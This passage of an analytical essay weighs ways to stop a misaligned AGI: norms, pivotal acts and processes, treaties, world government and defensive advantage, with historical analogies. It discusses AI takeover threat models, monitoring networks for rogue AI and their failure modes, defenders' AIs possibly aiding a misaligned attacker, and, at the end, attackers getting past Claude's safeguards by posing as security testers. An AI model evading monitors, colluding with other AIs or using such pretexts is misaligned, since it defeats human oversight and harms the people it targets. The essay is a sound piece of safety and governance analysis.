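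Researchers around the world condemned him, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China's earlier guidelines had ruled out such pregnancies but carried no criminal penalty, so in 2021 the country made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. The norm against such pregnancies survived. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, Russia's health ministry called such work premature, and no birth is known to have followed.

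Nobody has counted the teams that could have done what He Jiankui did. If there were a thousand, the norm held for 99.9 percent of them, the same success rate as in the calculation above. That rate is respectable for germline editing, where the breach directly affected three children and the law could respond afterwards, but it would be too low for a technology where a single breach would be catastrophic.

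### Mirror bacteria and the call not to build them

Mirror bacteria are a closer analogy to AGI, because a single release might be irreversible. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms use only one form in their DNA and only one in their proteins. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but immune systems might not recognise it, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it.

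In December 2024, *Science* published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), in which 38 scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They argued that once a safeguarded version existed, others could remove the safeguards fairly easily. Most of the group had begun as sceptics. Two of them, the biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, had once hoped to help create mirror life, as Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* recounts.

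Mayer's article is supposed to change the minds of would-be builders. Would-be builders of mirror life did change their minds, but according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, their own analysis persuaded them. They had examined the evidence in a 299-page technical report, which goes much deeper than reading somebody else's conclusions.

An earlier warning had much less effect. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a 1992 article, also in *Science*, which said that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life". The EU, the United States and China still went on to fund mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019 (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Even a correct and prominent warning can fail to stop the work for decades.

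The 2024 call spread much faster. In 2025, 96 biotechnology experts signed a statement agreeing with its conclusions, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and several philanthropic funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror organisms. That June, the UK government's *Mirror life* (2025) reported that an expert roundtable favoured preventing the creation of replicating mirror organisms, though the roundtable's views are not government policy. In February 2026, a Chinese and an American policy organisation jointly affirmed that nobody should ever create mirror organisms. In July, Ireland knew of no group actively trying to do so.

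This is an impressive response in under two years, but it hasn't been tested. Ireland reports estimates that mirror life is 10 to 30 years away, so nobody has had the chance to break the norm. Researchers also give up little by holding back. Adamala and colleagues want research on mirror molecules to continue, but they expect few benefits from mirror bacteria, since chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways. AGI, by contrast, could bring enormous profits and military power, and the companies closest to it are competing to build it.

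People also disagree about mirror life. The US National Academies report a variety of views on the threat and a lack of significant evidence for assessing it. They also call for unambiguous milestones at which researchers would stop, and suggest that one might be a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A norm is easier to keep when people can see where the line is. An embryologist knows whether a clinic has implanted an edited embryo, but an AI developer may not know that a system is misaligned until it is too late. A norm for AGI would therefore have to forbid something visible, such as training above a certain scale, which would also rule out some harmless systems.

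### Where the norm needed law

Adamala and colleagues proposed restrictions as well as persuasion. They recommended prohibiting research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and preventing the production of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They also suggested monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks and considering new laws. Anyone who still tried to create mirror bacteria should face several difficult, expensive and slow steps.

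The research organisation RAND reached a similar view in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which lists three reasons why someone might create mirror life: they reject the scientific concerns, believe the risks are controllable, or expect to gain a biological weapon they could control. A better article might win over the first group and some of the second. It could encourage the third, because a more vivid description of the danger would make the weapon more appealing to them. Kalra and colleagues nevertheless consider secrecy infeasible, since the materials and skills are available worldwide, and favour openness backed by monitoring, verification, legislation and treaties.

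RAND's goal is a world in which every actor capable of developing mirror life "chooses not to, now and in the future", which is almost Mayer's condition. To achieve this, RAND wants the United States to work with China from the start and to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects others of doing so. That promise makes sense because a country gains nothing by also having an uncontrollable organism. A similar promise about AGI would be much harder to make, because a government might believe that its own system would be safe and would protect it from everyone else's.

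Binding rules are still mostly being drafted. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief of March 2026, warns that progress could lower the cost of attempting a mirror organism and allow more actors to try, and calls for "red lines" and a dedicated global forum. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is preparing recommendations on where governments could set guardrails. Two of its four co-chairs signed the 2024 call. So even in a field with few builders, little to gain and at least several years to spare, the people who spread the warning are also trying to create a means of enforcing it.

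### The four questions, asked of an idea

1. Whom does the act make powerful? Almost nobody at first. If the article succeeded, whoever revised it would have unusual influence, because the whole field would build, or decline to build, on that person's advice. A failed takeover would strengthen the governments and armies that enforced the ban.

2. What must happen next? The idea has to reach practically everyone able to build AGI, including each year's newcomers, and they have to act on it even when they fear a rival. The 1992 warning failed at the first of these steps, and He Jiankui shows how the second can fail.

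3. What then holds the danger down? In the pure version, only the readers' own restraint does. A sturdier version adds colleagues who report violations, suppliers who refuse to serve violators, and eventually courts. With each addition the arrangement depends less on shared belief and more on enforcement.

4. Who could misuse it, and who could end it? Nobody can seize a conviction and turn it against the world, which is the proposal's great merit. But a government could use the article's authority to suppress rivals, and an error in a text that everyone trusted would become everyone's error, so that all projects might fail in the same way. Any capable reader can end the protection by having a change of heart, and nobody else need notice.

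## Starting a process that builds an institution

The campaigners against mirror bacteria began with a warning and later asked for laws and treaties. Supporters of other proposals aim to build an institution from the start. They accept that something must keep everyone from building a misaligned AGI, and they want many governments and companies to set up the institution together, in stages, so that no single group seizes control on the way. Mayer's claim is no objection to these proposals, since their supporters openly seek a controlling structure. They have to show that the stages will lead to a strong enough institution in time.

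### Critch's case against acting alone

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch criticised a plan he had often heard, in which the first company to build a safe AGI uses it to shut down every other project by force. He thought such a plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. According to his summary in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), other companies would fear that the planner was about to destroy the world by mistake, and would race to be first with a pivotal act of their own. The planner would also need staff willing to violate property law and state borders, and its chief executive would have to worry that one of them might slip out with a thumb drive and use an AGI against the company for what they saw as the greater good.

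The harm could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that the plan takes three years to prepare and that fear of it doubles the yearly hazard rate from 0.2 to 0.4. The chance of surviving those three years then falls from 55 to 30 percent, before the company has carried out the plan.

Critch was happy for humanity to have ways of disabling dangerous hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI developers were not the ones planning to use them. He expected a company to develop other startling capabilities on the way to AGI. It could show these to influential outsiders, who might then help bring in regulation. One reader objected that "humanity should do X" is not a plan, because people who worry about AGI can't hand the job to the United Nations if they have no way of making it care.

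Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, a decisive change that many actors bring about together. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed all of it, but a process if several states and companies each did part of the work, such as designing the emitters or installing them in their own jurisdictions. Critch thought a process would be safer, because the world would change piece by piece, and easier, because nobody would set off alarms by trying to change everything alone. He did not predict that humanity would manage it.

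He asked readers to assume that the immune system would be pivotal, because he wanted to discuss only how such an outcome might come about. But the outcome matters as much as the route for the question of control. No matter how many people had built it, the finished network would be a standing enforcement system, because the emitters would have to stay in place for as long as rogue AI was possible and somebody would have to keep monitoring the world's computers.

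### Who would run the emitters

In the comments under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky asked what sort of world dictatorship would operate the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He thought that until Critch made his proposal more specific, nobody could tell whether it was less frightening than burning all GPUs.

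Two other commenters tried to work out what would trigger the network to fire. One, a specialist in hardware and software systems, thought a non-nuclear pulse weapon would still need an explosive charge, which would make the network a set of missiles aimed at computers. The specialist proposed keeping attackers out with a cluster of machines that inspects internet traffic and can send only fixed-format alarms to a supervising computer with no internet connection. Each machine signals a hundred times a second that it is still working, and people review every alarm before anything fires.

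This design might stop a rogue AI from taking over the supervisor, but it doesn't specify how to recognise a rogue AI from outside. The other commenter saw four possibilities. A crude detector will shut down harmless computers everywhere if it triggers easily, and miss the real danger if it doesn't. A precise detector that nobody updates has to recognise AI systems that did not exist when its makers finished it. If the makers do update it, an attacker can target the updates.

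Even an excellent detector would make mistakes at this scale. Suppose it checks 100 million computers once a day and wrongly flags one check in a billion. It would raise a false alarm every ten days on average. People would have to decide each time whether to destroy somebody's equipment, possibly in a hostile country.

Sharing the work of building the network does not settle who makes those decisions. If each state can refuse a shutdown in its own territory, a state that hosts a rogue system can protect it. If no state can refuse, the operators can overrule any government within its own borders.

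### Slower, and two senses of "safer"

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, pointed out in the same discussion that calling a plan "safer" can mean either that it is less likely to cause a bad outcome or that a bad outcome is less likely to follow it. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration blocked tests for the virus. This reduced the harm that faulty tests could do, but the lack of testing did far more harm. An AGI project that waits for many partners to agree may be less likely to cause a bad outcome itself, but a bad outcome may be more likely to follow because a careless competitor can overtake the project.

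The size of the hazard determines which consideration matters more. An act might end the danger today but risk causing the catastrophe itself, while a process might cause no harm but take five years. With a yearly hazard of 0.2, the chance of surviving the five years is 37 percent, so the act is better if its own risk is below 63 percent. With a hazard of 0.02, the chance of surviving is 90 percent, so the act is better only if its own risk is below about 10 percent. Much of the disagreement between Critch and his critics is therefore about how close the danger is. The comparison also makes the act look better than it is, because it leaves out the years in which rivals learn of the plan and react.

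Bensinger had two further worries. A plan with many layers and participants is harder to inspect, so its flaws may go unnoticed, and design by committee can ruin a good plan. But he welcomed the idea of pivotal processes and objected mainly to treating pivotal acts as shameful to discuss. He put the chance that a pivotal process would save the future at 2 to 5 percent. His opponent in the thread gave the same figure for acts planned as pivotal. Neither derived the number from anything, and their opposing estimates seem to rest largely on intuition about whether big changes come suddenly or gradually.

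Another commenter argued that a company's attitude hardly matters, because an aligned AGI would tell its owners whether to act alone or with others. This may be true once the AGI exists, if its owners listen, but rivals would already have been reacting to the company's plans for years. A process could also finish before any AGI exists and prevent anyone from building one until researchers have solved alignment.

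### One act or many

Some people reject the idea of a single decisive act. A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* compared AI to a nuclear power plant. He granted that heroism sometimes works, since an armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and safely shutting down the reactor. But for AI, he suggested finding forces that already pull in a good direction, such as profit, culture or a useful piece of mathematics, and strengthening them.

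A reader commenting on Mayer's essay made a related complaint about the term. The reader argued that if AI takes months or longer to become overwhelmingly capable, many actions by people and AI systems will probably reduce the risk gradually, and that speaking of one act sounds authoritarian to anyone in practical politics. Mayer answered that any sequence of steps can be given a single name and treated as one act, and that uploading a human also takes many steps over a long time. A plan can include conditions, so that later steps depend on how the world responds. For Mayer, a plan is pivotal if carrying it out would save the world with very high probability, however many steps it has.

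This is logically fine, but grouping steps under one name doesn't make anyone able to carry them all out. A company that uploads a researcher can perform most of the steps itself, but a campaigner whose plan is "the United States proposes, China agrees, everyone else signs" controls none of its steps. Each party can refuse, and may wait to see what the others do.

A plan's chance of success also depends on whether every step has to work or any one is enough. Suppose a plan has five steps, each with an independent 80 percent chance of working. If all five have to work, the plan succeeds 33 percent of the time. If they are layers of defence, any one of which is enough, it succeeds more than 99.9 percent of the time. Critics who expect extra steps to ruin a plan are assuming that every step has to work, while people who compare AI to a power plant are thinking of layers of defence. Critch's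 immune system has both kinds of step. Secure computers and pulse emitters back each other up, but the emitters have to cover every jurisdiction, and one large country without them leaves a gap that emitters elsewhere can't fill.

### Three ways to begin

The process could begin with a single project that many parties have reason to trust. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, considered what a group should do if it could build an aligned AI alone but could not organise a multinational project. Her most important rule is that the group commit never to make anyone predictably regret supporting it or not opposing it. The group would obey international law, share useful technology, compensate economies it disrupted, stay out of conflicts between states, and use superhuman persuasion only to argue validly for true conclusions.

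Kosoy's main exception to the legal rule is for preventing a catastrophe at least as large as a nuclear war. If a laboratory is about to release a lethal AI, and neither persuasion nor the authorities can stop it in time, the group may sabotage it. The project would therefore be an enforcer of last resort from its first day. Its promises might calm rivals beforehand, but once it was strong enough to carry out the exception, nobody else could force it to keep those promises. A reader noticed that the central rule would still allow the group to punish people who had failed to help, and Kosoy agreed that the rule should also forbid threats. The plan needs a very capable AI that its makers can trust to interpret all these commitments, a much greater requirement than for a machine that destroys GPUs.

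David "davidad" Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture would involve other people earlier. People and AI systems would build a formal model of the world, representatives of different groups would negotiate what an AI must and must not do in it, and an AI would act only on plans that had passed a mathematical check against those rules. One supporter cited it as a concrete example of a process that respects many people's preferences, but granted that it may not be feasible in its current form. The representatives would have a say before the system had any power. But somebody would have to choose them, and a plan that ended the danger would still bind developers who were not represented in the negotiations.

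The process could also begin with a moratorium, an agreed halt to dangerous development. It needs no advanced AI, and a handful of governments could start one. Its critics doubt that it would last until alignment research had caught up. Some of its supporters would therefore use limited AI systems to strengthen it over time, for example by improving computer security and chip tracking. A moratorium strengthened in this way would itself be a pivotal process. The danger is that states outside the agreement could suddenly find that others have far more powerful enforcement tools. One of Critch's critics proposed a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research as an easier trial run. This research makes pathogens more transmissible or more deadly, and far fewer people work on it than on AI.

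Negotiating a treaty takes longer than having a few governments declare a moratorium, but a treaty can settle in advance who inspects, who judges a suspected breach and what happens to the violator. A moratorium that lasts will have to settle the same questions, so the two approaches tend to become alike. In both cases, a majority that has consented to a rule would be enforcing it on a minority that has not, whereas in a takeover a minority enforces its own rule on everyone else.

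### Why a world government is only a borderline case

Arbital rates a world government with powerful monitoring as only a borderline pivotal act. This seems odd if institutions can end the danger, but part of the reason is presumably that monitoring holds the danger off without ending it.

Arbital puts "dangerous" in quotation marks when it describes the technologies the regime monitors, which suggests that the regime could misjudge which ones are dangerous. A world government might monitor uranium and smallpox perfectly while encouraging AI companies to build whatever they liked. Its officials would have to recognise the danger of AGI, and keep recognising it even when voters or rulers asked for AGI's benefits.

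The same government, or a smaller institution, would be a much better candidate if its founding charter included an alignment research programme and a test for when it was safe to lift the ban.

### When a small start grows strong

A treaty between two countries or an office with ten inspectors can't stop everyone from building a misaligned AGI. Either would have to grow, and some institutions grow much more easily than others.

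Let x be the share of the relevant states or companies that have joined, B the benefit of membership once everybody is in, and C its cost. If the benefit rises in proportion to membership, others want to join as soon as

x × B > C.

With B at 10 and C at 3, the tipping point is 30 percent membership. Below that level members gradually leave, while above it each new member makes joining more attractive to the next. A free-trade area works roughly like this.

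An agreement not to build AGI has an extra difficulty. The more developers hold back, the more the remaining one stands to gain by going ahead, because it has fewer rivals. Let T be that temptation when everyone else has joined, and suppose it also rises in proportion to x. A party then joins only if

x × (B − T) > C.

With T at 6, the tipping point rises from 30 to 75 percent. With T at 8, it would be 150 percent, so the institution could never sustain itself. Its founders would then have to raise B, for instance by giving members chips or access to safe AI systems that outsiders can't get, or lower T by catching violators before they profit. T is much smaller for anyone who believes that an AGI would probably kill its makers, so spreading an understanding of the danger helps even if it would fail as a safeguard on its own.

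### Coal and steel, and the bomb

In 1950 the French foreign minister Robert Schuman proposed to pool French and German coal and steel, the materials of war industry. Part of the purpose, according to Jebari and Adler's *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (2025), was to make war between the two countries "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". Six states founded the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952. Its High Authority could impose a levy on coal and steel companies and fine them for breaking the rules, without asking national governments each time. The six added a general common market in 1958, and the arrangement eventually became the European Union.

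Steelmakers had little to gain by staying outside the common market. Members also benefited from ordinary trade every year, and would have done so even if no war had been coming. And the founders asked for little at first. When governments tried to move faster by creating a joint European army, the French parliament rejected the treaty in 1954.

The Baruch Plan required countries to agree to nearly everything at once. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority should own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear work, starting with the mines. The authority would inspect every country, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs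 first, and would not give up the veto. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The temptation was very strong in this case because one state had the decisive weapon, its main rival expected to have it soon, and each feared being at the other's mercy during the transition. More modest nuclear institutions came later. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 24 years after Baruch's speech. The chance of surviving 24 years is under 1 percent at a yearly hazard of 0.2 and about 62 percent at 0.02.

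The Coal and Steel Community had advantages besides its small start, so its success doesn't show that small starts succeed and grand ones fail. Its six founders were all on the same side of the Cold War, and the United States protected them and encouraged their union, so the institution grew inside an existing security structure. It also never controlled nuclear weapons, the most dangerous of the time, and France, one of its members, tested a bomb in 1960. An institution for AGI would have to bind the United States and China, rivals with no protector above them, over a technology that both expect to be decisive. This is much closer to Baruch's problem than to Schuman's. Founders can still copy Schuman by choosing a first task that members would want anyway, such as sharing information about accidents.

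### Whether history is heading there anyway

If strong forces already push states towards world institutions, a small first step only needs to work with those forces. Jebari and Adler draw on theories of international relations to argue that such forces likely exist. They define a world system of governance as global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that members accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. Either a world state or a voluntary union of sovereign states would qualify.

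They find such a system predicted in three schools of thought:

- Realists hold that states seek security because nobody above them can provide it. Some realists after 1945 reasoned that nuclear weapons, which let even a small state destroy a large one, give states a reason to submit to a common power.
- Constructivists explain what states do by ideas such as honour and recognition. Alexander Wendt argues that people and states will struggle until everyone recognises them as equals, that only a world state can guarantee this, and that one will therefore emerge, at a guess within about 200 years.
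- Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce one another until conflict is virtually impossible. Robert Keohane adds a reason why institutions persist, which is that they cost a lot to set up but little to keep.

Jebari and Adler also explain why such a system would reduce danger even without policing anyone. Rivalry makes states careless, as when the Soviet biological weapons programme accidentally released anthrax in 1979. AGI developers who weren't racing an enemy could take more time over safety, so each would be less likely to produce a misaligned system.

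The three predictions are less of a consensus than they seem, because they come from rival theories. If one school is right about what drives states, the others are at least partly wrong. Each school also has members who don't share its prediction. The realist John Mearsheimer argues that institutions merely reflect the interests of powerful states, and that oceans prevent any single state from dominating the world. Jebari and Adler answer the point about oceans by citing nuclear-powered fleets, satellites and cyber warfare, but leave the point about institutions to the liberals who dispute it. The point about institutions matters more for AGI, because the outcome depends on whether the leading state would let an institution bind it.

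The evidence for the timing is weaker still. Jebari and Adler suggest that a world system would come within a few centuries, citing the growth of international law and of trade, which rose from about 25 percent of world output in 1972 to about 63 percent in 2022. Most of that rise came before the 2008 financial crisis, so the trend may already have flattened. They also cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed the same, humanity would have about a 69 percent chance of getting through the 200 years that Wendt guessed. For a 90 percent chance, the yearly risk would have to average about one in 1,900.

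Some world systems would also fail to prevent misaligned AGI. A careless company in a peaceful union of democracies could still build it. The theories give some reason to think that historical trends favor an institution for AGI in the long run, but little reason to expect one before somebody builds the dangerous system.

### What exists in 2026

MIRI's technical governance team has written the full text of an example agreement that would delay superintelligence until it can be developed safely. The team also describes how to build up to the agreement in stages, and how to find and monitor existing AI chips. The agreement would create a controlling structure with a condition for ending it, but it binds no state because it is only a research organisation's proposal.

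The AI employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", is further from enforcement, since the government capacity it calls for does not exist yet. The letter may still matter later, because an institution would need people who understand the technology and want to help, and employees inside a company are well placed to notice when it breaks the rules.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk little beyond its reputation. It also leaves out the Chinese companies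 that publish most of the strongest open models. Still, outside auditors who regularly look inside the companies could become inspectors if a law later gave them the power to stop a project.

Four days earlier, after a summit with President Xi, the American government had announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue with China, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) describes the plan. The dialogue can't compel either government to do anything, even to report an incident truthfully. But it involves the two states that any serious agreement would have to include, and both might want its first task done for their own sake, as France and Germany wanted to cooperate on coal and steel.

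None of these efforts can make a developer stop. The draft agreement includes the necessary powers, but nobody has joined it. Important members have joined the accord and the dialogue, which lack those powers. A government signing a binding version of any of them would matter more than another hundred signatures on a letter.

### Four answers about institutions

1. Whom does the act make powerful? A letter or a first round of talks makes almost nobody powerful. The people who draft the rules gain influence that is easy to overlook, since later members usually have to accept what the founders wrote. Kosoy's trusted project is the exception, because it would be stronger than everyone else from the beginning.

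2. What must happen next? Other parties have to join, pay, admit inspectors and accept judgements against themselves, and each of them can refuse. All of this has to happen before somebody builds a misaligned AGI, and the nuclear institutions took decades.

3. What then holds the danger down? The institution does, and unlike the other indirect acts this one names its controlling structure in advance. It protects the world only as far as its inspectors can reach, so a large country outside it could undo the work of all the members. How strong the institution would have to be is a separate question, and so is whether good defences could spare it part of the job.

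4. Who could misuse it, and who could end it? Whoever defines a "rogue" AI could use the definition to shut down a competitor or a political opponent. A voluntary accord ends for a company on the day it stops complying. A treaty is harder to leave, but a great power that walked out could take much of the world's computing with it, and its rivals would then have every reason to follow.

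## Relying on defence instead of prevention

A great power that left a treaty against misaligned AGI could undo the work of everyone who stayed. But if the rest of the world could withstand whatever that power built, nobody would have to stop it. Such a defence is the most direct challenge to Mayer's claim. Even a very loose controlling structure keeps people from building misaligned AGI, whereas with defence they would go on building it and others would contain the results.

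The defence would have to almost never fail. Twenty developers who each have a 1 percent yearly chance of producing a misaligned AGI would produce about twenty of them in a century. For a 90 percent chance of containing all of them, each attempt at containment could have at most about a 1 in 190 chance of failing. If the number of developers doubled every decade, there would be about 2,000 such systems over the century, and the limit would be about 1 in 19,000.

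These figures assume that defenders learn nothing from their successes. If the chance of failure starts at 10 percent and halves after each system they contain, they have at least an 81 percent chance of containing every system, however many there are.

### Assadi's three conditions

The idea that defence could replace government also appears in Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which considers the broader problem of "evolutionary futures", where competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. These futures closely resemble Bostrom's scenarios of competition among advanced minds. Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory.

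Assadi names three conditions, any of which could in principle prevent it. The first is a world government, which could ban practices that give an advantage but nobody wants. He finds the trends ambiguous, since political units have grown from bands to large states, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. A world government could form by agreement or by conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and he suggests that another such jump might raise the share of the United States or China from 15 percent to 95 percent.

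The second condition is strong multilateral coordination, in which the parties enforce rules on each other. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered places, drew lots for starting places, and moved along one place each day. Anyone who took another fisher's place had to deal with that fisher, so the group needed no outside authority.

States find this harder because they hide their strength from each other and can't guarantee how they will act later. Assadi thinks technology might help, for instance if rivals jointly built machines to enforce a treaty. But he also describes a 2015 contest to write a program for verifying nuclear disarmament that would secretly give false results while looking correct to expert readers. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real weapon.

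The third condition, a strong defensive advantage, removes the need to agree. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, the hunter-gatherers there didn't have to take up farming to survive, because no farmers could come and displace them. If future communities could protect themselves equally well, each could live as it chose and ignore its competitors.

Assadi combines the conditions in a formula:

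P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

This is only a lower bound, because a world government might exist and still fail to prevent the outcome. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi put the product at about one tenth but gave no separate figures. Probabilities of 80, 50 and 25 percent would give that result, and so would 46 percent for each, so we can infer little from his estimate about how likely he thinks a defensive advantage is. He said he didn't know which side would have the advantage, and that people have little control over it because it depends on what gets invented. He was more hopeful about promoting coordination, which would also reduce other risks such as war.

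Assadi's third condition doesn't apply straightforwardly to misaligned AGI. In the interview, he imagined that every state owned a bomb that could destroy the world, so none dared attack another. He mentioned the objection that it is odd to call such a bomb defensive. The difference between such a bomb and a defence is crucial for AGI, because a misaligned system could set off any of the bombs.

A true defensive advantage would also make it hard to remove an AI that has taken over a small country. Its neighbours would be safe as long as it couldn't break out, but it could keep trying. The same advantage would make it harder for an institution to force a hold-out to stop. Technology that favours defence therefore makes a controlling structure less necessary, but also harder to set up if one turns out to be needed.

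### Barten's argument and the reply

Otto Barten, who works on reducing existential risk, expects defence to fail. In *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, Barten (2023) argues that because the leading laboratories don't seem to be planning a pivotal act, regulation would have to keep unsafe actors away from powerful AI even after somebody had solved alignment. He adds that regulation strong enough to exclude almost everyone could be extended to everyone, which would remove the danger without solving alignment.

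Barten grants that aligned superintelligences might instead protect the world indefinitely, but he bets that offence will beat defence. He does not argue for this in detail, and elsewhere he lists the question among the main ones he wants settled.

A commenter on Barten's essay argued for defence. An AI aligned well enough to do research and run industry and security forces could develop the best possible technology and build an industrial base in space, where nobody yet owns the resources. An AI introduced later might match its technology but would have far fewer resources. The larger civilisation could block biological weapons with physical barriers, detection and sterilisation, find any software flaw that an attacker with fewer resources could find, and launch millions of interceptors against each nuclear attack. The commenter concluded that a ban would almost never still be necessary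 after AGI unless the first systems were poorly aligned.

Suppose the defenders' industry doubles every year for ten years before the attacker starts. They then have about a thousand times the attacker's resources, and keep that lead if both sides grow equally fast. If the attacker doubles every six months instead, it catches up in ten years, so somebody has to notice it before then. The attacker may not need to catch up if defence takes more resources than attack. If stopping an attack takes fifty times the resources of mounting one, defenders with a thousandfold lead have to devote 5 percent of their resources to defence to stop an attacker that uses everything it has.

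Barten replied that an AI aligned to people would need their agreement before building such an industry, and that most people would find it "dead scary" and want to rein it in. He also doubted that every AI able to take over the world could build a large industrial base in space. The commenter answered that growth this fast could let whoever achieved it disarm its rivals safely, unless the rivals matched or stopped it. Governments would have to choose between trusting a deal with their rivals and racing them.

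This answer weakens the case for defence as an alternative to control. A power strong enough to outbuild every future attacker could probably also overrule every other government. Even if it chose not to, the others would depend on its restraint. The plan would avoid this dependence only if several powers grew at similar rates, but then each would have a much smaller lead over a newcomer.

The commenter also considered a weapon that no amount of wealth could stop, such as vacuum collapse, a speculative process in which a small disturbance would tip empty space into a lower energy state and destroy everything it reached. The commenter argued that the larger civilisation would discover such a danger first and could then negotiate a treaty for AI to enforce or, failing that, safely impose a ban.

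But a ban of this kind is a controlling structure. Defence would limit the structure to a few technologies, so people could go on developing AI freely. The size of this gain depends on how many such weapons exist, which nobody knows. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is about this question.

The ban would have to come quickly. A civilisation with nearly all the world's researchers would probably make the discovery first, but others might learn of it and copy it with far fewer resources, as Moonshot came close to GPT-5 with perhaps a tenth of the computation. The inspectors and the means of enforcement would therefore have to be in place before anyone knew what needed to be banned.

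### Whether the defenders' own AIs are safe

The commenter's argument assumes that the first powerful AIs are aligned. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) makes the bolder claim, deliberately without caveats, that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. It also claims that detection matters more than prevention.

In the discussion under *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, a critic objected that AIs would be far more alike than people, because the most powerful one could copy itself until it occupied most of the world's computers. The critic added that different AIs might become misaligned for the same reason. A respondent said the critic was treating the ratio between defence and attack as infinite without giving a reason. The respondent conceded that a misaligned superintelligence could destroy the world, and claimed only that people have a chance if the other side is completely outmatched.

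The reply is partly right, since no known law makes one attacker equal to a whole civilisation. But it doesn't address the point about similarity. If the defenders' systems share the attacker's fault and would help it, having more of them makes humanity less safe. Defence therefore reduces the need for everyone to solve alignment, but the defenders still have to solve it or find ways to use AIs safely without trusting them.

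### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

Whether attack or defence has the advantage can depend on how much both sides invest. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) model the attacker's chance of success as a function of each side's investment. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, increasing both investments together helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender once it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

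A simplified software example shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same chance p of finding any given flaw. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability p × (1 − p).

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws only the attacker finds, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
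|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

As AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to search code for flaws, conditions shift toward the bottom row of this table. The defender is safest there, but may have to go through the less safe middle rows first.

Two assumptions in the model favour the defender. The first is that the list of flaws is fixed, though programmers add new ones whenever they change the code. The second is that every fix reaches every machine. Even if the defender found all 100 flaws, but each fix had a 1 percent chance of never reaching a given machine, that machine would have a 63 percent chance of at least one open flaw.

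### Software can be patched, bodies can't

In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. The systems found 54 of them and fixed 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

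Attackers benefit from AI too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded. The attackers got round Claude's safeguards by pretending to do legitimate security testing, so keeping the best models closed doesn't reserve them for defenders.

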